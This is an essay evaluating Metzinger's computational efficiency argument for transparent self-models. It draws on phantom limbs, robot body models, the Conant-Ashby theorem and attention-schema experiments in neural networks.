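# The computational efficiency argument for transparent self-models

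## Self-models, and what makes one transparent or opaque

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own body, abilities or current states. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain keeps estimating where her arm is and how it is moving, and uses that estimate to steer her hand. She experiences her arm rather than an estimate of it. Such a self-model is usually called "transparent" because the person looks through it to the thing it represents, as one looks through a clean window at the street. A self-model is opaque when the system represents it as a representation, and so as something that could be wrong.

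The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a short summary of his book *Being No One*, argues that transparency saves a brain with limited time and resources a great deal of computation. If this computational efficiency argument is sound, natural selection would have favoured animals that use a self-model without representing it as a model, and training that rewards success at tasks might put a similar pressure on artificial systems. How much of this follows depends on what "transparent" means, and the word has several meanings that are easily confused.

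### The arm as a model

Phantom limbs make it easier to believe that the arm a person feels is a model. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes an experiment by the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran with a patient named Philip, who felt a phantom left arm that he could not move. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in an open box and had Philip put his right hand on one side of it, so that the reflection appeared where his left hand would have been. When Philip tried to move both arms together, he felt the left arm move, including the elbow and wrist. When he closed his eyes, it froze again. Philip had no left arm, so what he felt moving must have been a representation of an arm in his brain.

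The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, here a pattern of neural activity. The content is what that state represents, here a left arm in a certain position. The neural pattern does not itself have the properties of an arm. The content can be false, as it was for Philip, even though the vehicle is real. Content can also concern what is only possible, as when someone imagines lifting a heavy box before deciding whether to try.

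Metzinger uses "self-model" only for an integrated representation of the whole system. The looser definition used here also includes partial representations, such as a system's estimate of its own skill at a single task.

The remaining term is meta-representation, which means representing a representation as a representation. "My arm is to the left of the cup" is about an arm, while "My sense of where my arm is may be off" is about a representation of an arm, and treats it as something that can be accurate or inaccurate. A computer that copies a file containing a robot's body model is not meta-representing, because nothing in the copying process represents the file as a description of a body, or as one that might be inaccurate. Meta-representation does not require language. Metzinger (2019), in *Dretske on transparency*, distinguishes a conceptual kind, which applies a category to an inner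 state, from an attentional kind, which only picks out the state and makes the system process it at higher resolution.

### Metzinger's definition

Many philosophers define transparency by saying that introspection reaches the content of an experience and never its vehicle. Metzinger finds this too crude, because people sometimes notice features of the vehicle and not every experience is transparent. He defines transparency by which stages of processing attention can reach. The brain starts from ambiguous signals and settles the ambiguities step by step until it arrives at a definite result. That result appears as a plain fact about the world if attention can reach nothing else, but a person who can also attend to some of the earlier steps can recognise it as something her own mind has put together.

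Metzinger condenses this into the principle that the degree of phenomenal transparency is inversely proportional to the degree to which earlier processing stages are available to introspective attention. ("Phenomenal" means belonging to conscious experience.) He gives no unit for either quantity, and a literal inverse proportion would make transparency infinite when availability is zero, a case he describes simply as full transparency. The safe reading is that transparency decreases as availability increases.

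Speed is probably one factor in whether a representation is transparent or opaque. Metzinger points out that some representational processes run faster than attention can resolve, while others run slower. People can't notice a visual scene being assembled because the process finishes too quickly, but a chain of reasoning is slow enough to observe.

His examples range from transparent to opaque. Ordinary perception is at the transparent end, since a reader experiences the paper in their hands as simply there. Bodily feeling is also at this end, and it is the example that matters most for self-models. We feel pain and thirst without noticing the process that produces them, and we experience the felt body simply as our body.

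Deliberate thought is at the opaque end of the range. Someone doing a sum in her head is aware that she is manipulating figures and that her answer may be wrong. Likewise, a runner who wonders whether her knee is injured knows that she is forming an opinion about it, even while the ache feels like direct information from the knee. A person's self-model can therefore have transparent and opaque parts at the same time. Daydreaming is an exception to the opacity of thought, because a daydreamer stops noticing that she is producing the scene. On Metzinger's reading of the research on mind-wandering, what people call conscious thinking runs automatically for at least two thirds of conscious life, so controlled reasoning, his example of opacity, is the smaller share.

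Emotions lie between the transparent and opaque ends and can move from one toward the other. Metzinger describes a person who "just knows" that her partner is cheating on her. The betrayal seems as visible to her as the furniture. Then it occurs to her that painful discoveries in the past may have left her prone to jealousy, and what had looked like a fact about her partner begins to look like a state of her own that might be mistaken. She may go back and forth between these two views for a long time.

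Even vision is sometimes opaque. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube that seems to switch between two orientations, each with a different face in front. Metzinger holds that the experience is opaque during the very brief switch, after which the new cube looks as solid as the old one did. Afterimages last longer, and nobody mistakes them for objects in the room. In a lucid dream, where the sleeper knows she is dreaming, nearly the whole experienced world is opaque in this way.

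These examples describe experiences that readers can check against their own, but nobody has measured the underlying quantity. The Necker cube fits the definition well, because the viewer seems to notice the perception being constructed. The jealousy case fits less well. The jealous person changes her mind because she knows something about her past, and it is not obvious that her attention has reached any earlier stage of the processing that produced the suspicion. On Metzinger's account, attention reaching earlier stages is what makes the possibility of misrepresentation available to thought, attention and the control of behaviour. The jealousy case suggests that this possibility can become available in other ways.

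### Other uses of the word

Metzinger's notion of transparency grew out of an older observation about experience. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that when we try to examine the sensation of blue, we seem to look through it and see only the blue. Gilbert Harman similarly argued that if you try to attend to your experience of a tree, you will find only features of the tree. In this tradition transparency is a thesis about what people find when they introspect, and many of its defenders apply it to all experience. Metzinger treats transparency as a matter of degree and proposes a mechanism for it. He also notes that Moore, whom later writers often cite for the strong thesis, thought that a person who looked attentively enough could make out the sensation as well as the blue.

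Descartes is the source of a very different idea, that the mind is transparent to itself because one cannot be wrong about one's own current mental states. Metzinger rejects this on clinical grounds, since people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind from damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see. Phenomenal transparency is close to the reverse of Descartes's idea, because it consists in a person not knowing that she is dealing with a representation. It may also explain why his view is so tempting, since a state that doesn't seem to be a representation gives no hint that it could be a false one.

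In logic, a context within a sentence is referentially transparent if swapping one name for another name of the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true. "The morning star is a planet" stays true if we substitute "the evening star", because both names refer to the same planet. The same substitution may make "Anna believes that the morning star is a planet" false if Anna has never heard that the two are the same. Phenomenal transparency is a property of experiences, so a dog could have phenomenally transparent experiences even though it has no sentences.

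In AI policy, a system is usually called transparent when outsiders can inspect how it works. Whether a system is transparent in this sense doesn't determine whether it is transparent in the other senses. Engineers may be able to read every number in a robot's body model while the robot's own controller has no information that the numbers could be wrong. A neural network that no one knows how to interpret might also encode a usable estimate of how reliable its self-model is.

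### A version for systems that may not be conscious

Metzinger applies the term "transparent" only to conscious states. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher had suggested that the body becomes transparent when a person is absorbed in action and stops noticing it. Metzinger (2006) answered in *Reply to Gallagher* that if the body image really becomes unconscious at such moments, it is neither transparent nor opaque. He allows that a system can have a self-model without consciousness. In the same reply he describes second-order embodiment, in which a system has a single explicit representation of itself as an agent with a body, and its use of that representation helps to explain its intelligent behaviour. He suggests some advanced robots, many primitive animals and possibly sleepwalkers as examples. If the robots are not conscious, his term "transparent" does not apply to their self-models.

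Functional transparency is a working notion for arguments about capability and computation, and it keeps only the effect from Metzinger's account. A self-model is functionally transparent if no information that it is a fallible model is available to guide the system's behaviour. The test is whether the system can discount its self-model (give it less weight), revise it in response to signs of error, or suspend it (stop relying on it for a time) because it is a model. The reason matters because a self-model can change constantly as the body moves, even if the system has no way of registering that the model might be wrong.

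The working notion does not cover experience, and in people the two can differ. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a subject's hand, puts a rubber one in view, and strokes both in sync. The subject comes to feel the strokes in the rubber hand and to feel that it is hers. She knows it is rubber and can act on that knowledge, for instance by saying so. Yet Metzinger reports that when experimenters ask her to point to her hidden hand, her movement swerves towards the rubber one. In another version, the experimenters bent a rubber finger back into an impossible position, and many subjects pulled their real hands away, though only 2 of 120 reported actual pain. In these cases, the information that the body model is wrong affects what subjects say but not how they move their arms, at least not in time. So we must always specify which behaviour the functional question is about, and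 the answer can be a matter of degree.

The test does not apply to an old-fashioned household thermostat, because the thermostat has no self-model to be transparent or opaque. It contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a circuit. On a generous reading, the bend represents the warmth of the room. Metzinger cites a proof by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every regulator of a complex system becomes a model of that system, which could be stretched to cover the thermostat. Even then, the model would be of the room, since nothing in the device represents the thermostat itself.

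A factory robot arm, by contrast, can have a functionally transparent self-model. Suppose its controller stores the length of each segment and the layout of the joints, and uses them with the joint angles to calculate where the gripper is. This is a self-model, though a sparse one. Now suppose a collision bends one segment. The gripper lands two centimetres to the side of its target, and misses the same way on the next cycle, because the calculation still uses the old length. Sensors may update the joint angles hundreds of times a second, but this doesn't help because the error is in the stored length, which the controller never checks. An emergency stop would not make the self-model opaque either, if it halts the arm because a force has passed some limit. And if a technician recalibrates the arm, it is the technician, not the controller, who knows the model was wrong.

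A robot built by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006 can treat its model of its own body as doubtful. Metzinger uses it as an example of an unconscious self-model. The robot has four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two tilt sensors, and it starts with very little information about its own shape. It makes an arbitrary movement and records the sensor readings. A program then generates 15 candidate self-models that could explain the readings, finds the movement for which their predictions differ most, has the robot perform it, and uses the new data to improve the candidates. Once they converge, the program uses the most accurate one to work out a way of walking. If part of a leg comes off, the sensor readings stop matching the model's predictions, the cycle starts again, and the robot learns to limp.

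This machine passes the test. It revises its self-model in response to error, and in the search phase it chooses movements because its candidate models cannot all be right. The robot itself computes how much the candidates disagree, and the result determines what it does next, which is all the functional notion requires. This holds even though it was the engineers who knew that a body model can be wrong and wrote the search procedure to reflect that. The opacity covers only the shape of the body, and it is intermittent. While the robot walks, it runs on the one best model, much as the factory arm does, and it returns to the search when it gets a reading that the model did not predict.

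## The argument from limited computing resources

Metzinger states the efficiency claim in only a few sentences, and his wording varies between texts. Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, starts from animals that always had to keep their computational load (the time, memory and processing their representations use) low and make do with simple solutions. He argues that naive realism was an adequate background assumption for such animals. Naive realism here means the unspoken assumption that one is in direct contact with the world and with oneself. Animals that made this assumption could survive and reproduce, so their brains were under no evolutionary pressure to overcome it.

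A year later, in the *Précis*, Metzinger makes the stronger claim that transparency is a great advantage because it minimises computational load. He adds that naive realism keeps a system from getting lost in exploring its own mechanisms and so losing contact with the outside world. This second problem concerns attention, and a system able to examine its own mechanisms could also avoid it by seldom doing so.

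For the self-model in particular, he describes a regress. A system that models itself as currently modelling itself can then model that activity too, and if it carries on, the regress uses up its resources and paralyses it. A transparent self-model stops the regress before it starts, because the system takes what it represents to be itself and finds no model there to represent. He presents this as his hypothesis about why transparent self-modelling evolved.

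### How transparency arises and what it is good for

The 2004 article presents a hypothesis about mechanism and then one about function. The first is that the brain forms its representations too quickly and reliably for slower processes of meta-representation to catch. The second is that brains that worked this way saved resources, or at least lost nothing that mattered for reproduction.

The hypothesis about mechanism could be true even if the one about function is false. The blades of a fast fan merge into a disc because human vision is too slow to separate them, but this doesn't show that people benefit from seeing a disc. Transparency might be a similar by-product. An experimenter could test the mechanism by slowing down the construction of an experience and seeing whether it becomes opaque. Testing the function would require comparing systems with the same resources to see whether the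 more opaque ones do worse.

The mechanism gives some indirect support to the idea that opacity takes a lot of computing resources. If meta-representation is too slow to observe the construction process, a brain would need faster machinery to do so. But the jealous woman in Metzinger's example came to doubt her suspicion by thinking about her own past, which required no fast machinery.

### The argument in steps

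Metzinger never sets the argument out premise by premise. His remarks fit together like this:

1. An organism has limited time, memory and processing.
2. A self-model helps an organism to control its behaviour.
3. Representing the self-model as a model uses resources beyond those that the self-model itself uses.
4. The extra information does not bring enough benefit to repay its cost.
5. Natural selection therefore favours organisms with transparent self-models.

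The first premise is hard to dispute. An example in the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* helps in assessing the third. Baker compares the thought "I am hungry" with the thought "I believe that I am hungry". As Baker reads Metzinger, someone who thinks "I am hungry" activates only a transparent self-model. To think "I believe that I am hungry", they must also represent themselves as having the belief, and build this opaque representation into the transparent self-model already running. The second thought therefore probably takes more computation, though the example doesn't show how much more.

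A system can represent its self-model as a model once and stop there, as a runner does when she reflects that she may be wrong about her knee and thinks no further about it. If the regress were unavoidable, it would require unlimited computation, and premise 4 would follow.

If representing the self-model as fallible takes finite computing resources, premise 4 compares what the organism loses by doing so with what it gains. Let *c* be the loss over some period. Let *p* be the probability that in this period the self-model is wrong in a way that the organism could correct if it knew the model was fallible, and let *g* be what it would gain from the correction. Opacity benefits the organism overall when *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, and premise 4 amounts to the claim that *p* × *g* is less than *c*. Metzinger does not estimate any of these quantities.

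One of Metzinger's examples shows why *p* might have been low for much of the body model. He reports that after some time in space, astronauts tend to lose their sense of where the top and bottom of their body are. A colleague can restore it by touching the sole of the astronaut's foot, or reverse it by tapping the astronaut's head. The felt axis of the body is the brain's best guess, but it is experienced as a fact. On Earth, gravity keeps that guess correct nearly all the time, so our ancestors would have gained very little from doubting it.

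### What the Conant-Ashby theorem proves

Metzinger cites a proof published by Conant and Ashby in 1970 to support the idea that control requires a model. Their theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, while Metzinger's summary of it covers every regulator of a complex system.

Suppose a regulated system can be in various states *s*, and the regulator gives a response *r* to each. The state and response together determine an outcome, *z* = *ψ*(*s*, *r*). Regulation is good when the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

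If a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. It may still alternate between responses that lead to that outcome, but it can drop all but one of them and lose nothing. This leaves a fixed rule, *r* = *h*(*s*), with one response for each state. The regulator is a "model" of the system in the sense that this rule maps the system's states onto the regulator's responses.

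For example, an autopilot might have to keep a boat on course when the wind pushes it left, pushes it right, or doesn't blow. The best autopilot has one rudder position for each condition, and this table of three entries is its whole model.

The theorem applies in the same way whether or not the autopilot represents its table as a table. If an engineer added a component that registers that the table may be out of date, but the rudder still moved in the same way, the outcomes and their entropy would stay the same. The two autopilots would therefore be equally good by the theorem's standard. The condition that the regulator be simple does not count against the extra component either, because "simple" here only means that the regulator does not switch between equivalent responses.

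The theorem also takes the function *ψ* as fixed. If the rudder bends, the same response has a different effect and the old table is no longer the best one. The proof does not cover how a regulator might find this out. The table is a model of the wind. A regulator needs a self-model in this sense only if what it has to regulate includes its own body.

Metzinger's account of what a self-model does gives Premise 2 better support. In 2008, Metzinger describes the self-model as a module that an organism switches on when it wakes up, because the organism must then combine its senses with its movements and control its body as a whole. The *Précis* adds that a plan is useful only if the planner also represents its present state, since otherwise it has nothing to compare the imagined future with. These are good reasons for having a self-model, whether transparent or opaque. Bongard's four-legged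 robot, for instance, walked using a body model that it had earlier treated as doubtful.

### A saving that follows from the definition

According to Metzinger, transparency reduces the load because it is "synonymous" with missing information at that level of processing. Introspection has very limited access to the huge number of neural events that produce experience, and if the brain does not make information about these events available, it does not have to process that information.

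If transparency is just the absence of certain information, it saves computation by definition, as does every other kind of ignorance. Blindness saves a lot of computation, since vision occupies a large part of the human cortex, yet natural selection doesn't generally favour blind animals except in places such as caves, where there is nothing to see. Whether ignorance is an advantage depends on how useful the missing information would have been, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Metzinger's support for that premise is weak. He argues that naive realism was good enough for our ancestors to reproduce.

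The missing information he mentions is also mostly detail about neural events, and a system could leave out all that detail and still register the single fact that its self-model is a model.

The best reason to doubt premise 4 comes from Metzinger himself. He writes that once some opacity is available, a system gains a second major advantage: it can represent the difference between appearance and reality, and so take into account that some of what it experiences may be false. He calls the potential of this step "hard to underestimate", plainly meaning hard to overestimate. He credits the opaque part of the human self-model with our ability to step back from ourselves and judge critically what we take ourselves to be, and says he could not have written the *Précis* without it. He also credits the opaque part with making the human self-model so successful as a link between biological and cultural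 evolution.

So premise 4 cannot be true of every self-model, or of every part of one. Metzinger describes the felt body in people as transparent and reasoning as opaque. On his account, no person's conscious self-model is entirely opaque, because even someone who is thinking critically about herself still simply feels her body in the background. One could use this to defend a version of premise 4 limited to the felt body and to the conditions in which our ancestors lived. But the argument then gives no general reason to expect transparency. We would have to know, for each part of a self-model, how often it goes wrong and how much harm its errors do.

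### An advantage, or no pressure to change?

The 2004 article and the *Précis* also support different versions of the conclusion. In the *Précis*, transparency is an advantage, whereas in the article there was merely no pressure to overcome it. If transparency spread because it was an advantage, some animals must once have had more opaque self-models and left fewer offspring. An absence of pressure doesn't require such animals to have existed. Brains may have represented bodies long before any brain represented a representation, in which case transparency was the starting condition. Concluding from premises 1 to 4 that selection favoured transparency therefore requires the further assumption that there were opaque variants for selection to remove.

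The two versions lead to different predictions once opacity becomes useful. Suppose a species starts to live in groups where an animal that overrates its own strength gets into fights it cannot win. If selection favored transparency because opacity takes extra computation, opacity should appear only where its benefit outweighs that computation. It should tend to switch off when the animal is rushed or has no use for it, and selection should remove it if the fights stop. If there was simply no selection pressure for opacity, it was absent only because it was useless. Even a modest benefit should then be enough for it to spread once a suitable variant arises, and if the fights stopped, it would disappear only through the slow decay that affects any unused trait.

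The pattern in people today is compatible with both explanations. Perhaps the felt body is transparent because movement leaves no time for second thoughts, while reasoning does. Or perhaps opacity hasn't spread very far yet, since Metzinger believes that the thinking part of the self-model evolved very recently. Daydreaming may slightly favour the view that opacity takes computing resources to maintain, because thought loses its opacity when people stop directing it. But people may also have no need for opacity while daydreaming.

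Transparency might also have been an advantage for reasons unrelated to computation. Near the end of the 2004 article, Metzinger says that confusing itself with the content of its self-model makes an organism egotistic, and he calls the evolutionary advantage of this obvious. In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), an interview with Limanowski and Millière, he describes transparency as an evil trick of nature that forces organisms to identify with negative states. An animal that treated its pain as a possibly mistaken report about its leg might be slower to protect the leg. If this is why transparency spread, it would have spread even if opacity required no extra computation. Evidence that transparency helped our ancestors would therefore not establish the efficiency argument.

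### Criticism and replies

Nobody has tested the evolutionary story, and Metzinger doesn't claim otherwise. In a 2004 article he calls it a plausible assumption, and a table of the features of consciousness there gives only a suggestion followed by a question mark for the neural basis of transparency. He doesn't measure the resources opacity requires or compare species. Direct evidence will be hard to get, because fossils don't show whether an animal represented its self-model as a model. The advantages and disadvantages of transparency in living people and machines are easier to study, but they would only show what selection could have favoured.

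In the 2018 interview, Limanowski and Millière put to Metzinger a related criticism from the philosopher Josh Weisberg, who thought that the theory makes too much of the system conscious. Weisberg proposed that a self-model becomes conscious by being part of an unconscious model of the system's relation to the objects it deals with. Metzinger replied that Weisberg was right to demand unconscious mechanisms and an evolutionary story, and admitted that he himself had long stopped following the research in this area. His concession concerns how the brain models a subject's relation to an object, but the efficiency claim needs the same kind of support.

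Pierre Livet (2005), in *What is transparency?*, criticizes the notion of transparency itself, which he suspects conflates several things. Someone can be sensitive to earlier steps of processing without taking the result to be a model, for example by experiencing gaps in what she perceives or a sense that it is incomplete. A person who squints at a distant road sign may notice that she has not quite made it out, without thinking of the sign as something in her mind. Metzinger begins his reply with a different point, objecting that the idea that transparency implies the existence of what is represented confuses his notion with the logician's. Livet's point about sensitivity matters more for the efficiency argument. If access to earlier stages is separable from representing a model as a model, then showing that access takes a lot of computation does not show that opacity does.

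In *The Limits of Representationalism* (2005), Sonja Rinofner-Kreidl draws on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies experience as people live through it, to accuse Metzinger of a "fallacy of latency". She says he infers that experience is in some way illusory because the neural processes behind it do not show up in it, and she replies that something can work unnoticed without making the experience false. Metzinger had already qualified the talk of illusion in 2004, when he argued that the conscious self is an illusion that nobody has, since no one is there to be deceived. The efficiency argument does not depend on whether experience or the self is illusory, because a self-model can be both transparent and perfectly accurate.

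Rinofner-Kreidl's positive account bears more directly on efficiency. She agrees that smooth action requires some things to stay in the background. Values and purposes guide a person reliably as long as she doesn't examine them, and less reliably once she starts to compare them with alternatives. But she can bring what is in the background to the foreground whenever she turns her attention to it. On this account, smooth action requires only that people usually don't attend to certain information, whereas functional transparency requires that the information be unavailable. An organism that could doubt its self-model but rarely did so might get most of the benefit that Metzinger attributes to transparency and still be able to question the model when necessary.

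Metzinger no longer regards the concepts in his definition as settled. In the interview, he says that his analysis of opacity relies on concepts such as "earlier processing stages" and the distinction between vehicle and content, and that this distinction may soon look like a relic of armchair philosophy. He suggests that better tools might come from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Premise 3 would then need restating, because the extra computing resources that opacity requires could no longer be defined as those needed to access earlier stages.

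## A simplified self-model need not be a transparent one

A self-model can omit detail, such as the muscles that move an arm or the neural processing that works out where the arm is. It can also omit the fact that it is a model. A street map omits only detail. It leaves out nearly everything about a city, as well as the surveying that went into making it, but it is still labeled as a map, and a driver who reaches a river and finds no bridge where the map shows one will conclude that the map is out of date.

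Saving resources is a strong reason to omit detail from a self-model, because there is a huge amount of detail, it changes all the time, and a person reaching for a cup needs little of it. But the self-model's status as a model is a single fact that stays the same for as long as the model is in use. If a brain doesn't represent this fact, the effort of storing it is unlikely to be the reason.

Metzinger's definition doesn't separate detail from status, because it measures opacity by access to earlier stages of processing. In the *Précis*, for example, he describes a hypothesis that the brain treats everything within a very short interval as simultaneous, and so discards information about the timing of its own processing. He says this makes the fine structure of time transparent, but the brain has discarded only detail about timing.

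He also argues that simplification itself saves computation. When the brain settles ambiguous signals into one coherent model of the world, the systems that guide movement and attention have less information to process. They would benefit in this way whether or not the brain represented the model as a model.

Metzinger could reply that transparency is a blind spot in attention, not in theoretical knowledge. He says that discovering that experience is a representation does not change its basic architecture. This is a reasonable description of experience, but the efficiency argument is about how a system uses its resources. A woman who has only read that her sense of her arm is a model can use that knowledge when she decides to look before reaching.

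### Attention schema theory

The attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano first proposed in 2011, is the best-developed account of how a brain benefits from a simplified self-model. Graziano uses "attention" to mean the brain's way of processing a few signals deeply at the expense of the rest. The theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a rough model of it, much as it controls the arm using a model of the body.

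In *The attention schema theory* (2015), Taylor Webb and Graziano argue that the brain almost certainly has such a model, because it has to control its own attention, attention is complex and variable, and efficient control requires an internal model. The last premise is stronger than anything Conant and Ashby proved. Webb and Graziano also suggest a model of attention helps predict behaviour. Someone on a diet who understands how attention works will stay away from the desserts at a party, and a tourist on safari who sees a lion paying close attention to her will get back in the car.

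According to the theory, people believe in a non-physical mind because the brain's model of attention lacks detail. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, call the brain's model of the body a "shell" model because it contains nothing about bones, muscles or tendons. The model of attention similarly contains nothing about neurons or synapses. When a person looks at an apple and consults this model to describe what is happening, she finds something that has no physical parts but can move around and take hold of things. She therefore claims to have a non-physical awareness of the apple. Wilterson and Graziano prefer to call this a caricature rather than an illusion, since attention itself is real.

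The evidence for a link between awareness and control includes experiments in which a stimulus drew people's attention without their being aware of it. These people could not hold their attention on the stimulus, suppress that attention, or shift it to one side, even when doing so would have helped them. The theory predicts this result, but a weak signal might also impair awareness and control separately.

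In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano accepts that his theory is a kind of higher-order theory, which explains consciousness of a thing by a further representation of one's own mental processes. He adds that the attention schema is not an explicit thought. A model of attention is about something mental, but it need not represent itself as a model, so it can be transparent. The argument from control gives a reason for the brain to have a sketch of attention, but not for it to lack the information that this is a sketch.

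### Tests in neural networks

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small neural network to play a catching game to test whether a model of attention helps a system control attention. A ball fell through a 10-by-10 pixel grid, and the network had to catch it with a paddle. Random noise filled the grid except in a 3-by-3 pixel square, the "spotlight" of attention, which the network could move. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was. It contained no information about the ball or the fact that the spotlight removes noise.

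After 150,000 training games, the network with the schema scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5 points for keeping the spotlight on the ball, while a network trained without it scored about 0.4. The schema could have turned out not to help, because a noise-free patch in a noisy picture already shows roughly where the spotlight is, and a hundred extra inputs might have slowed learning. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without the schema. They also gave the network its schema, whereas a brain has to build its own.

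In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network would develop a schema by itself. They put a movable square in the second grid and let the network learn how to use it. The network learned to move the square in a way that carried information about the spotlight but didn't copy it exactly. This network scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball, and a network with an exact copy scored 3.73. A network that trained for a similar time without the square scored −0.39.

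They then measured how much the square revealed. A separate network identified which of 64 positions the spotlight was in with 61% accuracy from the square alone, 60% from the noisy picture alone, and 81% from both. Even a square that moved at random allowed 40% accuracy, which is a reason for caution about the 61% figure, as is the fact that the experimenters had fixed the square's shape and limited it to three possible moves. Still, the experiment is good evidence that simplification can be useful. The square only had to give rough hints because the picture supplied the rest of the information. When everything outside the spotlight was solid black, the picture made the spotlight's position obvious, and randomising the square's movements did little harm.

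Later experiments moved to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Attention in a transformer consists of scores that determine how strongly different parts of the input influence one another. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary evidence that a schema helps networks coordinate. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted that study's design. They trained some networks to predict their own attention while classifying images, then recorded one network's attention scores and trained another to tell real recordings from shuffled ones.

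When both networks had a schema, the judging network was right 80.87% of the time, against 52.78% when neither had one. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement came from the judged network's schema. Accuracy was 70.61% when only that network had one and 54.58% when only the judge did. One possible reason is that the networks with a schema switched off some of their attention scores completely, which may have made shuffled recordings easier to spot. Farrell and colleagues prefer the explanation that networks become more regular when they learn to predict themselves, as Graziano and others had found in an earlier study. They call such a network a more "transparent" target, but they mean that other networks can read it more easily.

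In a second task, two networks took turns colouring an image and lost reward whenever they coloured the same pixels. Pairs with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. So in these experiments a model of attention helped networks predict others and be predictable to them, but it made no significant difference to how well they classified images themselves.

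Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, come closest to testing simplification directly. They gave a transformer a module that matches its attention scores to the nearest entries in a learned list of patterns and reconstructs the scores from those entries. In one test, the transformer was given a picture of three clusters of dots. Depending on a task label, it had to classify either whether the clusters formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of the dots were in the upper half of the picture. The module raised accuracy from 78.66% to 96.71%.

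Most of the other gains were smaller. On images of eye disease, the best version of the module scored 83.46% against 83.44% without it, and two other versions did worse. The language results ranged from no significant difference on a sentence-similarity test to a rise from 58.70% to 62.38% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These results suggest that a compressed description of attention can be useful, but they don't show that it saves computation. The module adds the reconstructed scores to the original ones, so the transformer keeps all the detail and does extra work. Saxena and colleagues compared it with the same transformer without the module, so some of the improvement may come from having more trainable parameters.

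None of these experiments compares a transparent schema with an opaque one. In Wilterson and Graziano's game, the schema was always correct during training, so the probability *p* that it was wrong was zero, and information about its fallibility could not have improved the network's score. When they blanked the schema after training, the network's performance fell sharply, even though the picture still contained clues about the spotlight. Likewise, when Piefke and colleagues randomised the movements of the square, the tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93. Training had not rewarded either network for learning when to stop relying on its schema.

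In the transformer experiments, the schemas made errors, and the training procedure used those errors to adjust the networks. But the training procedure detected the errors from outside the network, like the technician who recalibrates the factory arm. A fair test of transparency would give two networks of the same size a schema that sometimes fails, and give only one of them a signal of when its schema is likely to be failing.

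### Why a system might represent its own states as simple

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers asks why people think consciousness is so hard to explain in physical terms. He wants an explanation of what they say and believe that doesn't assume they are conscious, so that it could apply equally to a machine that said the same things. Chalmers believes consciousness is real, and he doesn't think anyone has fully solved this "meta-problem", but he considers some partial answers promising.

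Chalmers uses the term "introspective opacity" for the idea that an intelligent system would need models of its own states to monitor them, and that these models would not show the underlying mechanisms. The term is confusing here because a state whose mechanisms are hidden from introspection is close to what Metzinger calls transparent.

Hidden mechanisms alone don't explain the belief that awareness is non-physical, since a system might have no view about what its states are made of. Chalmers discusses the philosopher David Armstrong's analogy with a stage trick in which a black cloth hides a woman's head against a black background. The audience doesn't see her head, so she seems not to have one. Similarly, people may go from not noticing anything physical in their mental states to thinking that nothing in them is physical.

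Chalmers adds that the models may represent some things as primitive, meaning not made up of anything else. Vision seems to present the red of a tomato as a simple quality of its surface rather than a complicated pattern of reflected light. Introspection may likewise present a person's awareness of the red as a simple, direct relation between her and the colour. Graziano's account fits this pattern because it treats awareness as the brain's simplified version of a complicated process.

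Efficiency explains part of this well. An animal looking for ripe fruit needs to know which fruit is redder, and representing each fruit's redness as a single value takes much less computation than fully describing the reflected light. But a simple description does not imply that the thing described is simple. A thermometer reading is a single number, for example, but it does not imply that heat has no underlying structure. Efficiency therefore explains why a self-model contains nothing about mechanisms, but not why anyone should conclude that there aren't any.

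Efficiency might also explain why a system concludes that whatever its self-model omits does not exist, if treating missing things as non-existent is a general rule that takes little computation. Many databases work this way. A railway timetable lists only the trains that run, so a passenger who finds no train listed at 3 a.m. rightly concludes that there isn't one. The rule avoids the need to store negative facts, but it is reliable only when the record is nearly complete. A brain's model of its own processing is far from complete, so a brain that used this rule would constantly draw false conclusions about itself.

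The felt arm contains no information about muscles, yet people do not conclude that their arms have none. They can look at arms, touch them and learn anatomy. Most people have little to compare their sketch of awareness with. If this is the difference, people believe in a non-physical awareness because they have a sketch, cannot easily check it, and have no information at the right moment that it is only a sketch. Efficiency accounts for the sketch, but the missing information still needs an explanation.

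That information may also have a limited effect. Wilterson and Graziano say that people can't choose to switch the caricature off, and someone convinced by their theory may still feel that awareness is non-physical. But she can refuse to treat that feeling as evidence. Her knowledge then affects what she concludes, as knowledge of the rubber hand affects what people say about it, without changing how things seem to her.

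### The case for leaving the status out

Defenders of transparency have a good reply to the claim that a self-model needs few resources to represent its status as a model. Suppose we add one pixel to Wilterson and Graziano's network that is always on and means "this grid is only a model". Because the pixel never changes, storing it takes almost nothing, whereas a full description of the network that moves the spotlight would have to list roughly half a million connections. But for the same reason, the pixel carries no information by itself, so it would not change how the network treats its schema. By the functional test, the network's self-model would still be transparent.

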